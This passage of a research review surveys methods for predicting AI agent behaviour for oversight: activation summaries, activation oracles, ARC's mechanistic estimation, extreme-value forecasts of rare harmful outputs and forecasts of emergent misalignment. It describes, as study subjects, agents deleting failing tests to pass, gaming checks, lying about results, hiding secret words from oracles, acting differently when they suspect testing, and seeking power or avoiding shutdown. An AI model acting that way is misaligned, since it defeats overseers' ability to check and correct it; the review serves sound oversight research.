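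Weaker hints were common but not very informative. A judge found at least one description supporting the link for 47 percent of the true claims, but also for 30 percent of the false ones. Adding these hints to the overseer's predictions from the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

Sometimes the descriptions misled the overseer about the cause of a behaviour. A user asked Gemma what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set for their channels, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from an unrelated tool's default setting. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the overseer concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Changing it eliminated the behaviour. Without the descriptions, the overseer noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt and predicted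 correctly.

When the autoencoder changed an overseer's answer, it usually changed it to "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that had an effect and rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that didn't, so overall accuracy changed little.

### Training a model on the experiments

The experiments were more useful as training data. The researchers trained a model to answer yes or no when shown its own transcript and a claim about an edit. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Claude Opus, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims from its own investigations of itself.

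Both models improved substantially, and on investigations they hadn't seen, their AUROC came within 0.03 of that of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. They also improved on conversations from a different source and on questions with planted hints. In one such test, users gave their own opinion before asking whether somebody had behaved badly. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that removing the opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it said so in 82 percent of the cases where this was true and 9 percent of those where it was false. The larger model still said so too rarely, in only 11 percent of the true cases and none of the false ones.

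The larger model's result is encouraging for overseers of equal capability, because its training didn't require a more capable teacher. The overseer could also be trained instead of the agent, since the small models learned to predict each other as well as themselves.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak overseers predict the effects of edits, but made strong overseers less accurate because the explanations' specific claims were often wrong.

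### Why the auditing games gave better results

In an auditing game, the transcript doesn't contain the secret. If a model is discussing plants and the concept "leaf" is unusually active although nobody has used the word, "leaf" is a good candidate for the secret. Training a model narrowly to have one peculiarity also tends to leave an obvious trace in its activations. In CHIVE, by contrast, the cause is something in the prompt, such as a parameter name. The overseer can already read it but has to work out which of many visible features matters, and a list of active concepts doesn't show this.

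The two kinds of test therefore measure different abilities. The games show that a summary can reveal something missing from the transcript, which would matter if the coding agent had a hidden motive. But agents whose motives arose in ordinary training may be harder to read than models that researchers trained to have a hidden motive. The CHIVE results don't show that the tools would fail to detect a hidden motive.

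Supporters of the tools might reply that they are meant to suggest explanations, which the overseer can then test in other ways. The CHIVE researchers examined this using four case studies from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including the answer in Russian. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the first three guesses included the cause that the autoencoder had revealed at least 60 percent of the time. An overseer trying to explain a specific behaviour may therefore need more help choosing between explanations than thinking of them. This applies less to searching thousands of transcripts for something nobody has noticed yet.

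### Blind spots in activation oracles

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on an agent's own activations made it worse at reading that agent. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained a separate oracle on each version's activations.

The effect was clearest for agents that gave clues about their hidden word and had no ordinary conversations in their fine-tuning. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on agents with a different word did so 71 percent of the time, and those trained on agents with the same word 35 percent. When an agent was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on an agent hiding "leaf" tended to miss "leaf" but could still find "moon". The differences were smaller for agents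 trained to refuse any request for the hidden word.

A simple classifier could still identify the hidden word from the oracle's own activations, even when the oracle didn't name it. Undoing the fine-tuning in some of the oracle's middle layers partly restored its ability to name the word. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training but never helped to answer a question.

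These were artificial secrets in a single small model, and not every tool will necessarily have this blind spot. In the reward-model game, the natural-language autoencoder began as a copy of the model under investigation and still revealed that model's motive. But a developer who updates an oracle along with its agent could make the oracle worse at detecting what the update introduced. It would be safer to also keep an oracle trained on an earlier version of the agent, and to test both oracles on agents with known secrets.

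### What a summary needs for prediction

Suppose a summary of the coding agent's activations mentions a deadline, a failing test and deleting files. The overseer has reason to look more closely at the ticket, but can't tell whether the agent would delete the test without the deadline. A more useful summary would report that the agent deletes failing tests in about eight of ten runs when the ticket is due the same day and in one of ten otherwise, regardless of who wrote the ticket. This summary links a feature to a behaviour, gives the size of the effect and indicates under what conditions the link holds. The overseer also needs to know how often such summaries have been right.

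It may be impossible to get all this from activations alone, because they record what happened in one run, while a causal claim is also about runs that didn't happen. The CHIVE paper suggests that the missing link may be found only in the weights, but that it could also be in the activations, where better tools or better use of the existing ones might reveal it.

An overseer that can intervene in the agent's computation can test directly whether what a summary describes affects the agent's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyme that it seemed to be planning to end with "rabbit". They edited the autoencoder's description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Such tests require running the agent, which the summary was meant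 to avoid, but the extra runs are worthwhile if the result applies to many cases. At 30 responses per edit, a CHIVE investigation needs 300 to 450 responses in addition to the original 30, but its findings about misleading parameter names could help predict mistakes in thousands of scripts.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can't be checked so cleanly, because nobody can simply edit the prompt to remove the suspicion and leave everything else the same. Anthropic found signs of unstated suspicion in 16 percent of Claude's transcripts from a test of destructive coding, compared with less than 1 percent of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that their measure rises and falls as expected when they make a test more or less obvious, but they don't claim that it gives the true rate. The overseer can use it to compare two tests, but not to tell how often the agent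 would have behaved differently without the suspicion.

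## Estimating behaviour from the weights without running the model

An overseer has to run an agent at least once to get a summary of its activations. But the weights exist before any run, and together with the input they determine the probability of every output the agent might write. Mechanistic estimation means computing an expected property of a network's output, such as how often it leaks a password, from the network's structure instead of from sampled runs. This is the main goal of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation. ARC's programme is the most literal attempt yet to predict a model without simulating it.

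The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives one reason for the programme: a highly intelligent system may not be fooled by the situations that testers set up, however many they try. An estimate computed from the weights involves no test for the agent to recognise.

### How structure saves runs

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the idea with a detector, a program that reads an agent's output and prints 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the overseer examines the detector and finds that it prints 1 only when three conditions all hold. For the coding agent, these might be that the patch contains a password, that it goes into a public file, and that it switches off the alarm for such leaks. Each condition holds for one input in a million. If the overseer also knows from the agent's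 structure that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about 3 million runs in total, compared with roughly 10¹⁸ to estimate the probability of a catastrophe by direct sampling.

Three million runs give only a rough answer, because the overseer expects to see each condition about once in the million runs allotted to it and has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A hundred times as many runs would fix that and still be very few compared with 10¹⁸.

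The assumption of independence is a bigger risk. Suppose that in one of every thousand cases where the patch contains a password, the same cause makes the other two conditions hold. The real probability is then about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, and the overseer would almost certainly not find the mistake in the 3 million runs. The overseer therefore needs evidence from how the agent works that the three conditions are independent.

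ARC imagines this evidence as an explanation in a formal language, perhaps as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. An algorithm would use it to compute the estimate, and ARC doesn't expect people to find or read it. Interpretability summaries, by contrast, are meant to be partial descriptions that a person or another model can understand.

### The matching sampling principle

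The average of N independent runs has an expected squared error equal to the variance of a single run divided by N. To reduce that error to ε² times the variance, an overseer needs 1/ε² runs, or 10,000 if ε is 0.01. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic method can always be at least as accurate as sampling in about the same time.

More exactly, for every network architecture M there is an estimator G. For every setting θ of the weights, there is an explanation π, at most about as long as θ itself, with which G meets three conditions for every ε:

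- It takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, or O(Time(M_θ) / ε²).
- Its error is no larger than that of sampling: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
- It is mechanistic.

Here M_θ(c, x) is the number the overseer cares about, such as the detector's verdict on the agent's output. The input has two random parts, the context c and the remainder x. The estimator is given c but not x, so it has to average over x. E and Var are the mean and variance over the variable in the subscript. For the coding agent, c could be a ticket and x everything that varies between attempts at it.

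Without the context, the principle would be trivial, because the explanation could just contain the answer, which is a single number and always fits. But an explanation of limited length has no room for a separate answer to every possible ticket, so it has to describe something about how the network works.

ARC believes the principle because it thinks an average doesn't differ from a sensible first guess without a cause. For example, a simple analysis might suggest that a circuit with 100 input bits and one output bit produces a 1 half the time, when the real figure is 49 percent. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs in a way that lowers the average, the explanation can describe that. If instead only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to produce a 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations, the explanation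 needs to record only that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator can then check all the combinations itself.

This example also shows why ARC conjectures only that its estimators can match sampling. With time for 512 combinations, the estimator has to estimate the rest, and its error is only a little lower than that of 512 random runs. ARC expects much larger gains for networks with a lot of structure, such as trained networks. The principle doesn't conflict with the time hierarchy theorem, because it allows the estimator as much time as the sampled runs would take. It is still a bold conjecture, since it would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

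### What counts as mechanistic

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule, given in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to parts of the network as well as to the whole.

Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, and a first analysis estimates its average output as 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because the runs change the estimate for only those 100 inputs and leave it at 0 for the rest. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator may answer 1 only when it has that explanation.

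This strictness makes sense for an agent that might behave well only when it suspects a test, though it looks absurd for an ordinary network. The rule allows an estimator to examine randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative. But the principle contains an undefined term, so nobody can prove or refute it, and researchers could disagree about whether a particular method counts.

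### Cumulant propagation

ARC's clearest success is with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. Each hidden layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a matrix of weights, where n is the network's width, and then applies a fixed function, such as ReLU, to each result. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained networks with random weights. They set out to estimate the average of each output when the inputs are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

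The algorithm tracks cumulants, numbers that describe a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, in one variable or in three jointly. For a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), all cumulants above the second order are zero, so these higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

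1. At the input, every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. In the matrix step, each neuron receives a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. Cumulants of weighted sums follow exactly from the cumulants of their terms. If the means are μ and the covariances are Σ, the new means are Wμ and the new covariances WΣWᵀ, where W is the matrix of weights.
3. In the activation step, ReLU changes the shape of each distribution. The algorithm approximates this change with a series of polynomials and computes the new cumulants from the old ones.
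4. In the truncation, the algorithm keeps cumulants up to a chosen order K and drops the rest. Otherwise the number of cumulants would soon become unmanageable.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for each layer. The first-order cumulants at the output are the estimate.

The mean and variance of a single neuron's output can be calculated by hand. Suppose the neuron has two independent standard Gaussian inputs with weights 3 and 4. The weighted sum has mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the mean after ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.399σ, which here is 1.99. The mean of the squared output is half the original variance, or 12.5, so the output variance is 12.5 − 1.99², or about 8.5. These formulas are exact and don't require running the network, whereas sampling would need about 21,000 random inputs to estimate the mean with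 a typical error of 1 percent.

The estimate first goes wrong at the next layer. Suppose the neuron's output goes straight into a second ReLU. That output is never negative, so the second ReLU changes nothing and the true mean is still 1.99. But an algorithm that keeps only the mean and variance treats the output as a Gaussian with mean 1.99 and variance 8.5, which would be negative about a quarter of the time. It estimates the mean after the second ReLU at 2.42, more than a fifth too high.

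In a wide random network, this error is much smaller because each neuron adds up hundreds of values with unrelated weights, and by the central limit theorem such sums are close to Gaussian. Wu and colleagues found that the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, so tracking one more order of cumulants in a network of width 256 reduces the error by a factor of roughly 256, apart from constant factors. This scaling depends on details that are easy to get wrong, such as computing each neuron's variance separately instead of taking it from the truncated series. When they removed this and one other refinement, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

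### Results on random networks

One run of a network of width n takes about n² operations per layer, so sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that the best version of their algorithm reaches the same accuracy in time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n faster. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and it requires ε² to be at most about 1/n². The researchers expect it to extend to ReLU.

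The researchers tested the algorithm on ReLU networks of width 256 and compared how many arithmetic operations it and sampling needed to reach the same accuracy. With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling. With four, the gain was usually between 10 and 100 times and sometimes over 100. With eight, the algorithm began to do worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. It often ran slower than sampling even where it needed fewer operations, because the researchers had not optimised the software.

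The advantage grew for rare events, which matter most to an overseer looking for catastrophes. Wu and colleagues made the last activation function output 1 when a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was a probability. They gave the algorithm about as many operations as 5,695 sampled runs would use. Its error was under 30 percent even for events with a probability of about 2 in a million, which that many runs would almost certainly miss. It remained better than the alternatives down to about 2 in 100 million. Below that, no method did much better than always estimating zero.

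Much of this gain came from the third-order cumulants, which measure skew. A bell curve with the right mean and variance can fit the middle of a distribution well but its tail badly, because even a little skew can change the tail a lot.

The approach also works on some problems outside neural networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) reports methods that roughly match or beat sampling for counting the solutions of random logic puzzles and for measuring the region where several random linear conditions all hold. The methods still do worse than sampling at estimating the permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones. All of these problems have random parameters, so there is no hidden structure and the estimator needs no explanation π.

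### Earlier experiments on language models

Before turning to random networks, ARC had tried to estimate how often trained language models produce rare outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words, with each token drawn independently. The task was to estimate how often the model's top choice for the next token would be a particular rare one. Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4 billion times on each kind of input to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be likely to produce the token even once.

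Importance sampling estimates how often a model produces a rare output. It searches for inputs that produce the output, runs the model mostly on those, and corrects for how much more often they appear in the test than they normally would. Suppose a model writes a certain token when, and only when, the input starts with a word that begins one input in a million. The overseer makes half the test inputs start with that word and counts each success as 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is the word's normal frequency divided by its frequency in the test (10⁻⁶/0.5). Half the runs succeed, so the average is 10⁻⁶, the correct probability.

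The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how often values from that distribution would produce the rare token. The better version splits the last layer's activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs could yield about 4 billion artificial ones.

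Both versions of importance sampling beat both versions of activation extrapolation, and all four beat ordinary sampling, though the simplest of them barely did. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of the two. Lower scores are better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, which suits an overseer who would rather overestimate a danger than miss it.

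All four methods ran the model, so none of them predicted its behaviour without simulation. Importance sampling also depends on finding an input that produces the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the function as random still gives an estimate of that output's probability. Importance sampling would similarly fail on an agent that misbehaves only in response to a trigger nobody can find. This is why ARC kept working on methods that use the model's internals, even though those methods had done worse in the comparison.

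### What is missing

No company could use cumulant propagation on its coding agent today, because the method relies on random weights and the agent is a trained network. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the Alignment Research Center's plan for extending the method to trained networks to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be to update the explanation of the network each time training changes the weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, so updating the explanation would require identifying which ones to keep.

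The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made little progress on this step. In 2025 it reported a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained. By June 2026 it still had no non-trivial example of finding structure that it fully understood, and it called continued failure to get one a serious warning sign. Today's language models have billions of parameters, but the largest trained model ARC more or less fully understood had 32, according to 4o4-ai's *algzoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1 500 parameters*, a summary of another ARC post.

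An overseer may also need more than the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code except what running it would show. Analysing model weights scrambled like this would be hopeless. ARC proposes watching the training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. A developer could do this, but an outside auditor who received only the finished weights could not.

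ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle also requires that finding the explanation take no more than about as long as training the model. This could double the cost of producing a model, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. Nobody has shown that an explanation can be found that quickly for a realistic network.

Depth is a problem even for random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If K is 3, doubling the number of layers would multiply the error by eight, while sampling error doesn't grow with depth. A coding agent poses another difficulty because it reuses the same weights for every token it writes. ARC expects networks that reuse their weights to be much harder to estimate than MLPs, since they can develop complicated structure even when the weights are random.

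The experiments also used inputs that can be described exactly in mathematics, which nobody can do for the tickets that customers will send. ARC proposes to learn the distribution of inputs from real examples and then analyse the model mechanistically. It accepts sampling for the inputs because nothing has shaped them to fool the overseers, whereas training may have shaped the model to look good to them. In a simple case, the overseer knows that the inputs follow a bell curve but not where the curve is centred. The overseer can estimate the centre from the examples and use the resulting curve to compute the model's average output. This is more accurate than running the model on the same examples. ARC has done very little work on harder cases.

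Finally, the estimate can be only as accurate as the detector that defines a catastrophe. An agent more capable than the detector may find harmful outputs that the detector accepts, and the estimate would count these as safe.

### The programme in 2026

In May 2026, ARC opened the problem of depth to outsiders by launching a contest with the platform AIcrowd. Entrants estimate the average outputs of random networks within a fixed number of operations. The first networks had 8 hidden layers and a width of 256. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced more than $150,000 in prizes and an increase to 32 layers.

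Contestants could use any method, and at least one entry beat random sampling with a method that wasn't mechanistic. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes running every 32-layer network on the same fixed set of carefully spaced inputs. The entry's score, which combines error with computing used, was 4.2 times better than the reference score for random sampling. Beating random sampling therefore doesn't show that a method used a network's structure. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling, but they apply only to the prizes for ideas, not to those for the best scores.

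Another part of ARC's original programme, mechanistic anomaly detection, is mostly on hold while ARC tries to explain why models perform well. ARC had hoped to detect when an agent's output looks good for the wrong reasons, but nobody has turned this goal into a precise mathematical conjecture.

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, points out in *Returning to ARC* that nobody can analyse how a current model works and predict from that what share of random maths problems it will solve, though anybody can measure the share by testing the model. In his view, ARC's programme depends on two assumptions. He thinks the first, that everything a computation does has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training.

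Christiano thinks ARC has about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also thinks there is a significant chance that, if the approach is going to fail, ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. He argues for trying anyway because the usual methods may stop working on more capable systems. In an interview that November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

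## Statistical forecasts of rare and future behaviour

If an overseer can't calculate from the weights how often an agent will do something rare, it can try to extrapolate from the runs it has already seen. Suppose an agent handles a thousand test tickets without leaking a password. By the 3/n rule, the leak rate is below about 3 in 1,000, so a company with a million tickets could still have nearly 3,000 leaks. But the agent probably came closer to a leak on some test tickets than on others, which a count of failures doesn't show. Statisticians can use these near misses to estimate how bad the worst of a much larger number of cases will be.

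### Extreme value theory

An engineer designing a dyke to withstand a once-in-a-thousand-years flood may have only a century of river levels. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics for such problems. Its Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is the equivalent of the central limit theorem for the largest of many independent values rather than their average. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches one of only three types of distribution, including the Gumbel distribution.

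When maxima follow a Gumbel distribution, each equal increase in level divides the chance of exceeding that level by about the same factor. If a river rises above 5 metres in one year out of 10 and above 6 metres in one year out of 100, it should rise above 7 metres in about one year out of 1,000, even if nobody has ever seen it that high. On a graph of the logarithm of the chance against the level, the points lie on a straight line that an engineer can extend to higher levels.

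*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models. Its basic quantity is a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows the behaviour in question. For the coding agent, a query would be a ticket. An agent that leaked nothing on any test ticket might still have had a one-in-a-million chance of leaking on one ticket and a one-in-10,000 chance on another.

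1. The overseer measures the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. It converts each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit.
3. It takes the ten highest scores and fits the line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
4. The highest score among n queries should be near the point where S(ψ) = 1/n, which is ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.
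5. It converts this score back into a probability, pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

Suppose the overseer tests 1,000 tickets. According to the fitted line, the riskiest 1 in 100 have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of a leak, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The corresponding scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so a is −5.68 and b is −19.52. For 100,000 tickets, ψₙ is −1.41 and pₙ is 0.017. The overseer should therefore expect about a 1.7 percent chance that the agent leaks a password on the worst of 100,000 tickets, compared with about 0.01 percent on the worst of the 1,000 test tickets.

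The same calculation is easier if we write p as 10⁻ᵏ. Each tenfold increase in tickets multiplies k by a constant, here two-thirds, so k falls from 6 to 4, then to 2.67 and 1.78. The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the starting figures. If the 1-in-1,000 figure were about three times higher, the forecast for 100,000 tickets would be 6.4 percent, and if it were three times lower, 0.3 percent. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line through ten points depends on which queries happened to be in the test. They also argue for a Gumbel distribution over the other two partly by analogy with how models improve during training, so the main support for the method is how well it works.

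### How accurate the extrapolations were

The main experiment used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw the answer out of another model. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save time, they measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. The models were versions of Claude from 2024.

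They compared the Gumbel method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so it extrapolates from typical queries instead of the worst ones. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the new queries | 1.67 (47) | 2.37 (235) |
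| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.80 (6) | 3.66 (4,500) |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply across all queries | 1.29 (19) | 2.52 (330) |

The Gumbel forecasts of the highest probability had a large typical error, a factor of 47, but 72 percent of them were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. An overseer would therefore usually get a useful answer and occasionally a very wrong one, with no margin of error to tell them apart. The method underestimated the danger in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. Testing 1,000 queries instead of 100 made its typical error almost five times smaller but barely helped the baseline.

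A model can give a harmful answer in many different words, so the probability of one sentence understates the risk. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each query and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5, probably partly because these probabilities were much higher and left less room for large ratios.

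Researchers also tested forecasts of misaligned behaviour that nobody had asked for. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, along with 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant. The forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. There, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

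The longest of these extrapolations covered a factor of about a thousand. A developer who tests 1,000 queries before releasing a model that will receive a billion has to extend the line by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

### Cheaper estimates for each query

The coding agent could disable a test with any of thousands of commands, so estimating the probability of one exact output would be of little use. Running the agent 100 times on each of 1,000 tickets would cost $2 million at $20 a run, and the 100 runs on any one ticket would still usually miss a behaviour with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring per run.

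Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. Wu and Hilton had used that method to search for dangerous inputs. Angell and colleagues keep the input fixed and sample from a more dangerous version of the model. They make this version by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless examples. For k replies x₁, …, xₖ from the steered model q, the estimate of the original model's risk is

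(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and steered models give to that reply. Suppose there is only one harmful reply, which the original model writes once in 10,000 attempts and the steered model once in five. In 500 samples from the steered model, the reply appears about 100 times. Each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 samples from the original model, it would probably not have appeared at all.

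In practice the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from small open models that don't write out their reasoning. A coding agent's run has hundreds of steps, and the ratio of probabilities may vary far more over such a run than over one reply.

The experiments also showed how much a single test can miss. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it always picked the most likely token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering a request for ways to spread xenophobia, but a 19 percent chance with the most effective of 25 ordinary paraphrases. An overseer who precisely measures the risk of one wording may therefore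 learn little about the risk when another user asks for the same thing in different words.

An overseer with risk estimates for many queries can forecast the highest risk in a new batch. If a share F of queries have a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. When F is 99.99 percent and n is 20,000, that chance is about 86 percent. The researchers estimated F from 30 percent of 7,725 paraphrased requests and used it to predict the risks in the rest closely. This was an easy test, though, because the split was random, so paraphrases of the same request were almost certainly in both parts, and the second part was only a little over twice as large as the first.

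### Forecasting a model before training it

These methods need a model to test, but a developer may want to know whether a planned round of training will make a model worse. The developer often can't tell by reading the training data. Researchers have found that training on examples with one narrow flaw can make a model misbehave in many other ways, which they call emergent misalignment. For example, a coding agent trained on polite but flattering replies to customers might also start lying about test results.

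*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark that measures how well forecasters can predict such effects. In each of its more than 5,000 questions, the forecaster is given a model, a training dataset and one of 16 kinds of failure, such as deception or sycophancy, and estimates the probability that the training will make that failure more common. The benchmark covers 17 models and 32 datasets. Ten datasets contain subtle misbehaviour in one field, such as sycophantic business advice, and six contain ordinary questions and answers. The other 16 are samples of real training data, most with 10 to 50 percent bad examples mixed in.

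To find the right answers, the researchers trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions on each kind of failure, with 20 attempts at each question. The answer is yes if the model chose the misaligned option significantly more often after training than before, and the increase was larger than harmless training usually causes in that model.

The five most capable models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and nine of the datasets were held out for the final test. A forecaster that had learned from weaker models therefore had to predict how stronger ones would behave after training on unfamiliar data. The test had 426 questions, and the answer was yes for 22 percent of them.

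| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.448 |
| Frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model trained on the task | 0.682 |
| How often each failure emerged in earlier training, used alone | 0.713 |
| Frontier models shown how weaker models turned out | 0.72–0.76 |
| Logistic model with four signals | 0.801 |

A table of past frequencies gave better forecasts than every frontier model given only a prompt, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The five held-out models did slightly worse than guessing when they forecast their own behaviour. No overseer could be closer to an agent in capability than the agent itself, so this result gives little support for relying on self-knowledge. But these five models were weaker than the frontier forecasters, and Chen and colleagues point out that they may simply be bad at forecasting.

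The most accurate forecaster combines four signals. The base rate, α, is how often the failure emerged in earlier training runs. An AI auditor samples the dataset and writes a report on it, and another model uses the report to score how coherently the data pushes towards the failure (γ). The highest such score for any of the failures is the spillover, B. The last signal, b, is how often the model already chose the misaligned answers before training. With each signal measured in standard deviations from its average, the forecast is

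1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b.

When every signal is average, z is −1.97 and the forecast is 12 percent. If γ and B are both one standard deviation above average, z rises to −0.07 and the forecast to 48 percent. γ and B are almost perfectly correlated, which may explain the odd-looking minus sign on γ, and leaving γ out doesn't make the forecasts worse.

A frontier model can also use these signals. When the researchers added all four to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt, its AUROC was 0.785, almost as high as the logistic model's. But its Brier score was 0.206, much worse than the logistic model's 0.134 and worse than the roughly 0.173 a forecaster would get by answering 22 percent to every question. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore ranked the cases well but gave them poor probabilities.

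The logistic model's forecasts extrapolated to more capable models because they barely depend on which model the developer plans to train, which makes that success less impressive. Three of the four signals are the same for every model, and the fourth has little effect. Chen and colleagues call the logistic model "mostly a dataset-level hazard estimator". A developer can use it to choose between datasets, but it provides little information about how one agent will differ from another.

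### What multiple-choice answers leave unproved

Choosing the misaligned answer from four options differs from misbehaving at work, and Chen and colleagues encountered this difference when they used their forecasts to filter training data. They took 1,000 ordinary chat conversations, removed those flagged by the forecaster's signals, and trained four models on the rest. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered data caused less misalignment than the full data in all four models. For GPT-4.1, however, removing the same number of conversations at random reduced misalignment even more.

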